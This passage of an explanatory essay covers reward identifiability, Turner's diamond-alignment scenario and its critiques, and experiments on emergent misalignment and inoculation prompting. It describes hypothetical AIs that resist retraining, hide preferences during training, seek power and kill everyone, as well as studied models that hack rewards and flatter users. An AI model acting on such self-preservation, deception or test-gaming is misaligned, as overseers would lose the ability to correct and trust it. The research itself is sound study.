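This time, though, the robot gets the bonus for pressing the button, whatever happens afterwards. Pressing left in A used to leave the robot in A, but after the move it leads to D. A bonus calculated for the old layout no longer cancels in the new one, so rewards that used to produce the same percentages can now produce different ones. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount rates, are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, as long as the two differ in the right way.

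Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that is easy to check. For two discount rates in the same corridor, we write one row for each cell, with 1 for the cell the right button leads to and −1 for the cell the left button leads to.

| From | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
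| A | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The reward is identifiable if and only if the number of independent rows is one less than the number of cells. The condition holds here because the first three rows are independent and the last equals the first plus the third minus the second. Observing a patient and an impatient robot with the same reward would therefore be enough to identify it, even if nobody moved a cell. A person could try something similar by comparing their choices when they have years to spare with their choices in a hurry, provided that hurrying changes only their patience.

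Rolland and colleagues also found a case that no number of agents can resolve. Suppose a lamp in the corridor goes on and off by itself. A robot that loves the light can't control the lamp, so it behaves just like a robot that doesn't care. The same problem arises with the weather or the stock market if the agent can't influence them.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Whether it matters that we can't tell if the robot loves the light depends on what we want to do with the answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise. Let f(R) be the data that an agent with reward R would produce, and let g(R) be what we want to calculate from the reward, such as the best behaviour in some new building. If R* is the true reward, the remaining ambiguity is harmless when

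f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

To predict what the robot will do, we need every reward that fits the data to give the same answer. If we only want to predict the robot in its old corridor, any reward that makes pressing right the single best choice in every cell will do. If we want to predict it after the engineer has moved D, a record from the old corridor isn't enough. How much a reward values the lamp makes no difference to our predictions until somebody installs a switch.

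If the robot could rank routes, including ones it never takes, one question could separate all three goals without any change to the building. Suppose it is asked to compare two routes from C, right-left-left and left-right-right. If it wants D, it prefers right-left-left, which reaches D immediately and is worth 1 instead of 0.81. If it likes pressing right, it prefers left-right-right, which is worth 1.71 instead of 1. If it only avoids A, it has no preference between them.

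People can answer questions like this about themselves, so they have an advantage over someone who only sees their behaviour. But a person who has never considered a route may form a preference while answering, as the students who put a price on poetry seem to have done.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

All these methods assume that we know how the agent turns its goals into actions. Amin and Singh's agents choose perfectly, and Cao and colleagues take the discount rates and the amount of noise as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) =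 π.

Many pairs fit the robot in the corridor:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Presses the button with the highest immediate reward | 1 for right, 0 for left |
| Presses the button with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for right, 0 for left |
| Presses right, whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Plans ahead well | 1 for D |
| Plans ahead well, but to get as little reward as possible | −1 for D |

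The robot in the top row is perfectly rational, because it could not have received more reward than it did. The robot in the second row gets everything wrong, and the one in the third row has no preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these three pairs of planner and reward function exist for any behaviour. In fact, every reward function fits every behaviour, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and does what the agent did.

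Moving D no longer helps to identify the robot's goal, because turning round and walking left to D fits both a robot that wants D and plans well and one that hates D and plans to get as little reward as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann let the policy π cover what the agent would do in every situation, so no further observation of its behaviour could settle the question. They also apply an earlier theorem to an assistant that tries to act on the agent's behalf. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the assistant's choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

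The obvious reply is that nobody would believe that a robot hates D but always fails to avoid it. Scientists also face many theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply by measuring a pair's simplicity with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

The proof starts from the fact that running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so a program for any fitting pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Adding a few lines to that shortest program is enough to build each of the three pairs at the top of the table. For example, the lines might say "give 1 for whatever this program would do, then take the action with the highest reward". If the behaviour takes 10,000 bits to describe, and the instructions for running the planner and for building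 each pair take at most 50 bits each, no other fitting pair can be more than about 100 bits shorter than these three. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few symbols, so a wish for D and a hatred of D are almost equally simple.

The proof assumes that the programming language is reasonable, which for Armstrong and Mindermann means that a short program can express operations like reversing a sign or picking the largest number. Without this assumption, someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and everything else takes pages to write. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, but this requirement is mild, and ordinary programming languages meet it.

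They prove that simplicity doesn't favour the intended pair over these rivals. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that for people the intended pair is much more complex. An account of a real person's goals has to specify their biases in detail, such as why an arbitrary number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgments about what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. The conjecture is plausible for people but not for the robot, since "plans ahead well and wants D" is about as short as a description can be.

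Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still ranks the same pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the extreme pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that someone could combine two such pairs, using one in some situations and the other in the rest. They also see no principled reason for the requirement.

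Looking inside the agent may help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's thoughts as a program, we could see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know which part of the program represented the cards, which is hard to establish in a computer and harder in a brain.

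### Mistaking means for ends

A wrong assumption about how people choose can do practical damage even if it is much less strange than assuming they plan to fail. Marklund and colleagues study an assistant that learns what Alice likes from her choices, such as picking vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she only wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

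Developers commonly train AI systems by showing people pairs of short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. The standard method assumes that people compare the reward within each clip. But people also consider where a clip is leading. Someone who wants the robot to reach D will prefer a clip that ends in C to one that ends in B, although neither shows the robot in D. The method then assigns reward to C itself.

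In reinforcement learning terms, the method conflates the *reward* of a state with its *value*, which includes everything the agent can expect to gain later. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method can learn the value function plus a constant instead of the reward. This happens when people compare single steps from the same starting point and their choices reflect both the reward so far and the value of the state each step ends in. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

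This mistake would do no harm in the corridor. The value of the cells rises towards D, and the robot can stay in D forever, so it would still go there and stop. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how it can be disastrous. We can picture the states as a lobby, a doorway and a last room. The lobby gives no reward, the doorway gives a reward of −1, and the last room gives a large reward. From the last room, the robot has to return immediately to the lobby, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can get to the doorway again.

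Suppose the last room gives a reward of 100 and the average wait is 98 steps. A full round takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the method has mistakenly given the doorway a reward of 5, because people were pleased to see the robot get that far. With this mistaken reward, a full round earns 1.05 per step, but standing in the doorway earns 5 per step. The robot therefore stays in the doorway for good and actually loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a little value mixed into the reward has this effect if the last room's reward is large enough and the robot can visit it only rarely.

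Something like this has happened in a video game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, which fits the explanation. Marklund and colleagues also give a hypothetical example, in which an AI therapist might keep a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder practising short periods of self-control, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards for these small successes would stop. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state case, and they concede that real learned rewards probably won't fit their exact definition of a mixture.

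The same value function is harmless in potential shaping. If Φ(s) is the value of s, the robot gets a bonus for entering the doorway but loses it when it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to stop there. The standard method goes wrong because it gives the robot the full value again at every step. Mill's miser makes a similar mistake when he counts his coins once as wealth and again as pleasure.

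Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a possible remedy that he developed with Marklund. The method assumes that each choice depends on both the reward in a clip and the value of the clip's last state, and it learns the reward and value functions together. This should work better if people do choose that way. If they misjudge how promising a state is, the method needs a further assumption about their mistakes.

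### Shared assumptions

People constantly infer each other's goals, and they often agree. If a man runs after a bus and misses it, hardly anyone concludes that he wanted to miss it. Because their theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as acting reasonably.

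This explains well why people agree, but it doesn't show that they are right, since observers who shared a false assumption would agree just as readily. Their judgments about other people deserve some trust because people have similar brains and bodies, and someone who wonders why a stranger is running can imagine running themselves. They have much less basis for judging a robot. The assumptions also vary among people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

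When computer scientists infer what people want from what they do, they usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips. This makes the problem solvable, but it leads them to mistake repeated errors for preferences. People can misread themselves in the same way. A man with twenty years of unfinished novels may conclude that he values his leisure if he assumes that he generally does what he wants, or that he loves writing if he assumes that he is a procrastinator.

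## A proposed AI trained to make diamonds

The robot in the corridor can't examine its own goals, so it keeps pressing right no matter how many different goals would explain its behavior. A more intelligent machine might try to work out what its habits were for and act on its conclusion. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes in detail a scenario where this goes well. Developers train an AI to care about diamonds while it is still simple, and it still cares about them after it becomes far more intelligent than its developers.

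Turner, an AI safety researcher, chose diamonds so that he wouldn't have to say what people value. Success means the AI makes a lot of diamonds, so he counts the story as a success even though the AI kills everyone. He admits he made up many details and that some will be wrong. He also thought general AI was more likely to come from language models than from the kind of training he describes.

### Shard theory

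The story relies on *shard theory*, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, describes human values as influences on decisions. In the theory, reinforcement forms these influences, which Pope and Turner call *shards*, and particular contexts activate them. For example, when a friend smiles at your joke, your brain's reward system responds. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke.

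A shard starts out much like a simple heuristic but can become more sophisticated. A baby who likes juice first learns to grab a pouch within reach, then to move around to find one, and later to keep track of where the juice might be. When several shards are active, each makes some plans more likely, which Pope and Turner describe metaphorically as "bidding" for plans. A reader compared this to an account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, in which separate brain regions specialize in behaviors such as fleeing and mating. Each region sends a signal whose strength depends on the circumstances, and another part of the brain lets the strongest through.

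Because shards depend on context, an agent need not have one set of goals that it applies everywhere. Turner gives the example of wanting pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. There is no simple answer to whether he values pretzels until he thinks about it and decides.

According to the theory, genes supply only crude reward circuitry, and people learn most of their values. Critics pointed out that political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, though genes probably don't encode any mathematics, and that genes might work by adjusting how parts of the brain learn. Another critic thought that most of the theory's true claims were already familiar from neuroscience. The diamond story depends more on whether artificial networks form shards. Turner claims only weak to moderate evidence that they do, from watching videos of trained AI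 systems that had learned the wrong goals.

### From approaching diamonds to seeking them

In the story, a large network first learns to predict images, text and other data, including a lot of material about diamonds, so it acquires the concept of a diamond before it receives any reward. It then learns to control a robot body by imitating people, some of whom are walking towards diamonds because they want them. After that, the developers start rewarding it for going near diamonds.

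Since the network already has a concept of diamonds, it should easily learn the rule "if there is a diamond, approach it". But it could earn the same reward by approaching gems, shiny things or objects in general. The developers therefore replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object or some other small object, and penalize the AI for approaching. They could also look inside the network and choose scenes between which only its internal signal for diamonds differs. They do this early, before the AI knows that it is in training, because an AI that knew could approach the right objects while hiding a preference for shiny ones.

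Turner thinks the developers don't need to define how pure a diamond must be or how its atoms must be arranged. The more strongly something activates the AI's concept of a diamond, the more strongly the AI approaches it, so it will seek typical diamonds. He adds that some people come to care about diamonds without anyone giving them a precise definition.

Next, the developers offer the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50 percent chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so they reward the AI for taking it and penalize it for choosing the certain two. This should make it care more about the expected number of diamonds. Turner isn't trying to build an AI that cares about nothing else, which he thinks would be extremely hard.

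The AI then moves on to harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, always with a diamond at the end. Each reward strengthens the skills that the task required and also the diamond shard, which made the AI want to reach the end. Diamonds are the only thing all the tasks share, so training strengthens the diamond shard the most. The AI's existing concept of a diamond already leads it to the reward, so training puts little pressure on the AI to replace that concept with a stranger one it forms later.

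This part of the story depends heavily on path dependence, and a commenter doubted that large networks have enough of it. Each update to a very large network changes the connections only slightly, so what it learned first may matter less. Each update also strengthens everything that would have helped to earn the reward, including rival rules. The network might then keep every rule that fits the data, and so could still value glittering things as well as diamonds. The commenter added that large networks also train on more data, which might restore the influence of early learning.

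Researchers could test some of this on smaller systems. Turner cites a finding that networks of different designs learn to classify examples in a similar order, and that stronger networks go on to learn more. If shards also form in a similar order, researchers could learn something about the early training of strong AIs by experimenting on weak ones, but much less about what happens once an AI can examine itself.

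### When the AI examines itself

Turner expects the AI to learn about itself because it has to predict its own future. Someone who doesn't know that pretzels tempt him will wrongly predict that he'll walk past the bag and leave the house. To avoid similar mistakes, the AI learns which shards influence which decisions, and then how further training is changing the shards.

At this point the AI has a reason to protect its concern for diamonds. Suppose it chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds it expects them to produce. If it lets training make it care less about diamonds, it will probably make fewer, so it rejects plans that would lead to this. Unlike people, it can also test an update on a copy of itself, or save its current state and restore it if its values start to drift.

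It needs these tools because training also strengthens other shards. Power helps with most tasks, so the AI comes to want power for its own sake, much as Mill's miser came to want money. By the time it can redesign itself, it has several shards, most of which matter only in certain situations.

| What the shard favours | When it mainly has influence |
|---|---|
| Acquiring diamonds | In most situations |
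| Being near diamonds | When the AI could easily bring some close |
| Seeing diamonds | When diamonds are nearby |
| Producing diamonds | When materials and technology are at hand |
| Gaining power | In most situations, especially when the AI could gain options or become likelier to survive |
| Getting reward | Where reward used to be easy to get |
| Playing and winning games | When there is a game to play |
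| Human approval (weak) | Near people, in the settings where training began |

These shards can lead the AI to work against itself. It might go to look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. If it had acquired the 100 first, it could still have looked at the nearby one afterwards. A consistent policy would serve several of its shards better. Turner expects the AI to adopt such a policy by turning its shards into a single utility function that applies everywhere, which he calls a "values handshake".

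Turner says that the handshake takes place among the shards active at the time, which could exclude some of them. The wish for human approval, for example, is active mainly near people, so it may have no effect on an AI that redesigns itself alone in a server farm. He also leaves open what would happen to the wish to be near diamonds if the AI had thought of itself as a robot and then discovered that it was a program running on many computers. It might decide that nothing can be near it any more.

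He is more confident that the AI won't try to activate its own concept of a diamond with something else. He compares this to a plan that would give him the strongest possible impression of spending time with his friends. He rejects that plan because he expects it would lead to daydreaming without any friends present, and he wants to see his friends.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued that the training would make the AI care about many things besides diamonds. An AI that only walks towards diamonds doesn't learn to think. The tasks that do teach it to think also reward other things, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently, and it may come to value those.

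Soares also expected the AI's concern for diamonds to consist of several narrower concerns. The AI might care about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being close to diamonds rather than there being any. A concern for closeness is particularly hard to rule out, because the developers reward the AI for going near diamonds. An AI that wants only to be near them will correctly ignore the sapphire and the chairs. It may also take the right gamble, if it expects to be near whatever it wins. But it will have no reason to make a trillion diamonds on a planet it will never visit. A concern for style is easier to test for, as long as the developers include some rough diamonds.

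Even a complete list of the AI's shards wouldn't settle what it would want after reflection. Soares points out that people who couldn't bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand others one by one can still drop a nuclear bomb. The same feelings could lead someone who notices this inconsistency to resolve it either by caring about distant people as much as they care about the people in front of them, or by caring about the people in front of them as little as they care about distant ones.

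The strength of a feeling doesn't determine whether it survives reflection either. A man may greatly enjoy mocking his opponents and feel only faint unease about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over. So even if the diamond shard dominates everything the AI does during training, it might not survive reflection.

Turner replied that Soares had given no reason to expect the other concerns to replace a concern for diamonds. Turner expected the AI to have both. An AI that likes glitter and diamonds still has a reason to make diamonds and to refuse any change that would stop it from making them. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and called this one of the main ways the plan could fail, but he thought fairly simple measures might prevent it.

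Turner suggested that the man gives up mockery because it conflicts directly with other things he cares about when he reflects, such as being kind. Making staples doesn't conflict with making diamonds in this way, because the two only compete for materials and energy. An AI that valued both could use one kind of comet for staples and another for diamonds.

Whether it would share its resources like this depends on how it combines its values. Suppose it values a diamond at 10 and a sheet of glittering foil at 1, but a diamond takes 10 units of energy to make and a sheet of foil only 0.1. If it simply adds up these values, each unit of energy is worth 1 when spent on diamonds and 10 when spent on foil. It will therefore make nothing but foil, although it values each diamond ten times as much. Now suppose that each additional diamond or sheet matters less than the one before, so that with D diamonds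 and F sheets the AI maximizes

U = 10 ln D + ln F.

It will then spend 10/11 of its energy, or about 91 percent, on diamonds.

Soares expected something like the first result. He thought an AI serving the scattered concerns it picked up in training would probably fill the universe with something other than diamond. Turner asked why the diamond shard wouldn't count against such a plan. The shard does count in the first calculation, but the foil outweighs it. Turner's argument is stronger when applied one step earlier, while the AI is still choosing how to combine its values. If it makes that choice mainly for the sake of diamonds, it will foresee all the foil and choose the second formula.

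### Influence over reflection

The argument that the AI will protect its concern for diamonds therefore assumes the diamond shard is already guiding the reflection. A commenter on the exchange doubted this and expected the AI's final values to come mostly from the one or few shards most closely tied to its planning, since planning eventually turns into reflection. A drive to learn or to gain power would then have an advantage over a liking for diamonds. The commenter compared the weaker shards to their own urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it. They plan around the urge but don't think eating ice cream is a fundamental moral good.

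Turner has reason to expect more from the diamond shard because the AI in his story gets diamonds by making plans, so training connects the shard to the planner thousands of times. But a desire for power would also have been involved in most of those plans.

Another commenter suggested treating reflection as another context in which to train the AI. The developers could have it think about its own values and reward it for concluding that it wants diamonds. This might work if they started early enough, but later the AI could work out which conclusion earns the reward and report that one regardless of what it actually concluded. Turner's proposal also relies on the diamond shard forming before the AI understands its training.

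Turner conceded that reflection is sensitive in some ways and needs much more serious thought, perhaps including a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. Another critic asked how anyone could learn that value formation is robust before depending on it. If developers find out how an AI resolves its conflicts only after it has become powerful enough to resist the developers, they can't use what they learn to train it differently.

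### A shard that favours people

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis considers the same kind of plan with people in place of diamonds. Developers would give an AI at least one shard that values humans, strong enough to affect how it reflects, so that its final values would include a good deal of concern for humans even if it also filled much of the universe with paperclips. Ruthenis thinks shard theory is basically correct, but he doubts that this plan would work. Even a good set of starting values might combine into something that trades humanity away, as the vain man traded his cars. To find out in advance, developers would have to follow the AI's reasoning until it was far beyond their own, which he thinks is hopeless.

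In the comments, Turner asked why a shard that values humans would support plans in which people die. He also didn't see why the shard would have to be perfect. His diamond story allows for occasional mistakes in training, which he expects to slightly weaken the resulting value but not ruin it.

Ruthenis agreed that the shard wouldn't support such plans. But he thinks that in an advanced AI, the shards have less power than the planner's interpretation of what they were for. In his deliberately unrealistic example, an AI cares strongly about people but doesn't mind if they lose a thumb. A weaker shard also makes it enjoy seeing people lose fingers. In trying to satisfy both, the planner discovers the exception for thumbs and concludes that tearing them off for fun is fine.

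He thinks that an AI could override even a perfect concern for humans. It might find a clever interpretation that combines this concern with its others, then ignore the original concern when the two conflict, as a camper ignores their alarm at a noise in a forest without predators. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the camper still wants to avoid an attack, which is the purpose of the alarm. To ignore its concern for humans in the same way, the AI would first have to conclude that the concern really served some other goal.

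The AI might never reach that conclusion if its concern for humans was active while it considered the idea. But the idea may come up in a form that doesn't activate that concern. Just as someone may calmly sign a torture order, an AI might accept an abstract principle about "all possible minds" before working out that it requires people to die. Turner would reply that an intelligent AI looks ahead to the consequences of adopting a principle. That should protect people if the AI looks far enough ahead and its concern for them responds to what it foresees.

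Ruthenis considers giving the AI another shard that would stop it from reinterpreting humanity as an instance of something broader. Most people have something like this, since they wouldn't let anyone kill someone they love and substitute a "better" person. But he suspects that building this shard would take as much control over the AI's mind as giving it the right values directly.

Later in the comments he became somewhat more hopeful that a different measure might work, which was to make an AI stop combining its values at a certain point, as he thinks deontologists do. Developers couldn't stop it too early, because it needs some general goals to cope with unfamiliar situations. He also noted that one value can protect another. A wish to be healthy might lead someone to get rid of their taste for crisps, but a wish to enjoy life might lead them to keep it.

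The plan he favoured in the essay avoids this kind of reflection. Developers would wait until the AI had a general planner, delete all its shards, and connect the planner directly to the AI's concept of human values or, more probably, of *corrigibility* (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). They would lose the practical knowledge in the shards, and they would first have to find the relevant concept inside the network.

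### From many outcomes to bad ones

Yudkowsky and Soares make the pessimistic case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book's argument about values relies partly on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them desires for other things, such as sex and sweet food, that used to go along with leaving descendants. Once people were clever enough to invent contraception, they could satisfy some of these desires without having children, and very few men try to father as many children as they can through sperm banks.

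The comparison is good evidence that training for one thing can produce a desire for another, and that the difference may not show until the agent has more options. This supports the claim that many outcomes are possible, but it doesn't establish that most of them are bad, let alone that a bad one is nearly certain. There are far more ways to misdeliver a letter than to deliver it, yet most letters arrive, because postal workers aim at one address and correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody knows how to aim an AI this well, and that a mistake with a superintelligence leaves no one to correct it, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

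One critical reviewer asked why an AI should end up with bizarre preferences when nearly all animals have fairly normal ones. People's taste for ice cream may have been hard to predict from natural selection, but nobody developed a taste for jet fuel. The objection only partly answers the book, because human desires are bound to look normal to humans, and an AI has no body to feed. But it does suggest that training narrows what an agent can come to want, even where it doesn't determine it.

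The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book more generally. The reviewer agrees with about half of what they say, but finds two implicit premises in the book that matter as much as its three explicit ones, and concludes that it proves "a fair bit less than what it states". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. A reader could accept everything Soares wrote about diamonds and still think an AI has a reasonable chance of keeping some concern for people.

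Turner would be satisfied with an AI that really helps people while also pursuing other goals, and he thinks a story about training one would be harder to tell but still possible. A small share of the AI's attention is enough for diamonds, because one percent of a galaxy's resources would make an enormous number of them. The same share could make everyone alive extremely rich, but only if the AI's other projects didn't kill them. In Turner's own story, the AI kills everyone even though it has a weak desire for human approval.

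## Language models given one trained behaviour

Nobody has built Turner's diamond maker, but researchers can test something like the first steps of his story on existing systems. They train an AI on one narrow behaviour and then watch what it does in situations the training didn't cover.

An early case came from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent could earn the reward by going for either the coin or the end of the level, much as the robot in the corridor could have wanted cell D or just liked pressing right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

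An agent's score can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same training still picked up the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, presumably because the coin often lay in its path. A baseline agent picked it up in 56 percent, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. This was enough for the agent to learn to go after coins anywhere in a level. When the coin is even a few steps short of the wall, reaching the coin is no longer the same as reaching the wall.

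The CoinRun agent learned only from its levels, whereas a language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including many accounts of why people do things. If someone then trains it to behave in a certain way, what it learns may depend on what sort of character would behave like that.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained finished language models further on a small set of examples, a process called *fine-tuning*. In each example, a user asked for help with Python code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole. The user hadn't asked for the hole, and the assistant didn't mention it.

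The models trained to write insecure code also changed in ways unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional misalignment* that the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model.

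An assistant that puts security holes in people's code might be careless, might want to harm those particular users, or might be malicious in general. Any of these could have produced the training examples, but only general malice would also lead it to recommend a dangerous medicine to a stranger.

Betley's team trained two further sets of models for comparison. One set was trained on the same requests with secure code as the answer. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing it for a class on secure programming. Neither set became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second set's training data differed from the original only in the requests, so the requests must explain the difference in behaviour. Betley's team suggested that when a teacher asks for insecure code, the assistant's answer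 makes sense without malicious intent.

This loosely fits Ngo's idea of conservatism. The models were already helpful assistants before the fine-tuning. A helpful assistant would write insecure code for a teacher but not for an unsuspecting customer, so training on the teaching examples required little change to the models' character.

Malice doesn't explain every case, however. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues propose that the models somehow perceived malign intent in the unpopular tastes. But the models may only have learned to be unlike an ordinary helpful assistant, which can mean either expressing unpopular tastes or praising Nazis.

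### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

The teaching examples suggested a way to control what a model learns. If an innocent request can make bad code harmless to train on, developers could add such a request to any training data that contains behaviour they don't want. Tan and colleagues did this, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) in a separate paper with the same main title. Both groups told the model to misbehave during training, then tested it without that instruction. They call the method *inoculation prompting*.

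In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and kept them when it answered unrelated questions. They then trained GPT-4.1 on the same answers with "You always speak in Spanish" added at the start of each example. Without that instruction, this model almost always answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but stopped using capitals.

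They got a similar result with another set of answers, in which the two habits never occurred together. Half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding such an instruction to either half alone produced a model that answered in the other language.

Tan and colleagues then tested emergent misalignment, using the insecure code, a set of answers that cheated on their tasks, and the unpopular tastes. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misaligned answers afterwards. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. One trained on insecure code kept writing it but no longer gave hostile answers on other subjects. Training with an instruction that described a malicious character kept the model from taking on that character in general.

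It might have been enough to train the model with one prompt and test it with another. To check, Tan and colleagues tried several additions to the insecure code examples:

- The sentence about a malicious assistant worked.
- A description of a model whose code often has a subtle error also worked.
- A placebo with nearly the same wording, but no mention of errors, did not.
- A meaningless string of characters did not.

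Another of their experiments suggests that an instruction works through the behaviour it leads the model to predict. They first taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Starting those examples with "You are Bob" reduced how much the model learned to answer in Spanish, and an instruction to speak Spanish reduced it by about the same amount. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the capitals, and nobody has explained why.

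Their proposed explanation is that an instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. Fine-tuning makes each training answer more probable by reducing a penalty of

−ln p,

where p is the probability the model already gives to that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.001 if nobody asked for Spanish and 0.9 if somebody did. The penalty is 6.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. In the second case, the model already does nearly what the training wants, so there is little pressure on it to become a Spanish speaker in general.

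### Cheating on tests

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on *reward hacking*, getting a good score without doing the task. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming problems that each came with one visible test. Every training answer was a program that simply returned the value the visible test expected. To measure cheating, they added two hidden tests and counted a program as a cheat if it passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones.

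A model trained on these answers without any added instruction learned to cheat. When the added instruction asked for code that passed the visible test and failed on other inputs, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly. Wichers and colleagues tried four such instructions, and with two of them the model solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was a cheat. They think the model learned useful things from the cheating programs, such as Python syntax and how to follow a request.

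Four unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the programming language C#, worked much worse. Training on the cheats as usual and then asking for an honest solution at test time also worked much worse. That request had to counteract a habit the model had already learned, whereas an instruction during training affected what it learned.

In another of their experiments, the training data did not distinguish honesty from flattery. A user proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, and the assistant praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through the steps. The user was right in every example, so agreeing with the user led to the same answers as agreeing with the truth. After training, the model was too ready to confirm wrong solutions, but less so if the training instructions had told it that the user was correct. Restaurant reviews created a similar ambiguity, because every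 training review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. A model could do well by judging the review or by looking for the word. Instructing it during training to rate such reviews higher made it rely less on the word afterwards.

The instructions that worked best were usually the ones that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before any training. In four cases, the correlations between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour beforehand and how well it worked were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. This supports the idea that a good instruction makes the behaviour unsurprising. In a fifth case, this method of choosing instructions failed because the untrained model didn't follow any of them.

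Small changes in wording could matter a great deal, though. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", a difference a person would hardly notice. The effect of these instructions on the model therefore depended on more than the meaning a reader would take from them.

In all of these experiments, researchers wrote or collected the bad answers and had the model copy them. A 2025 study of reward hacking by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined something closer to habit formation. The models learned by reinforcement, so they produced their own attempts and training strengthened whatever scored well. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, and only the answer counted towards the score.

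MacDiarmid's team found emergent misalignment in this setting too. They substantially reduced it by telling the models that reward hacking was allowed on coding tasks. This makes it less likely that inoculation works only when a model copies somebody else's answers. The team also found that ordinary safety training afterwards could leave a model misaligned in some contexts but not others. Anthropic has since used inoculation in training its production models.

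### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

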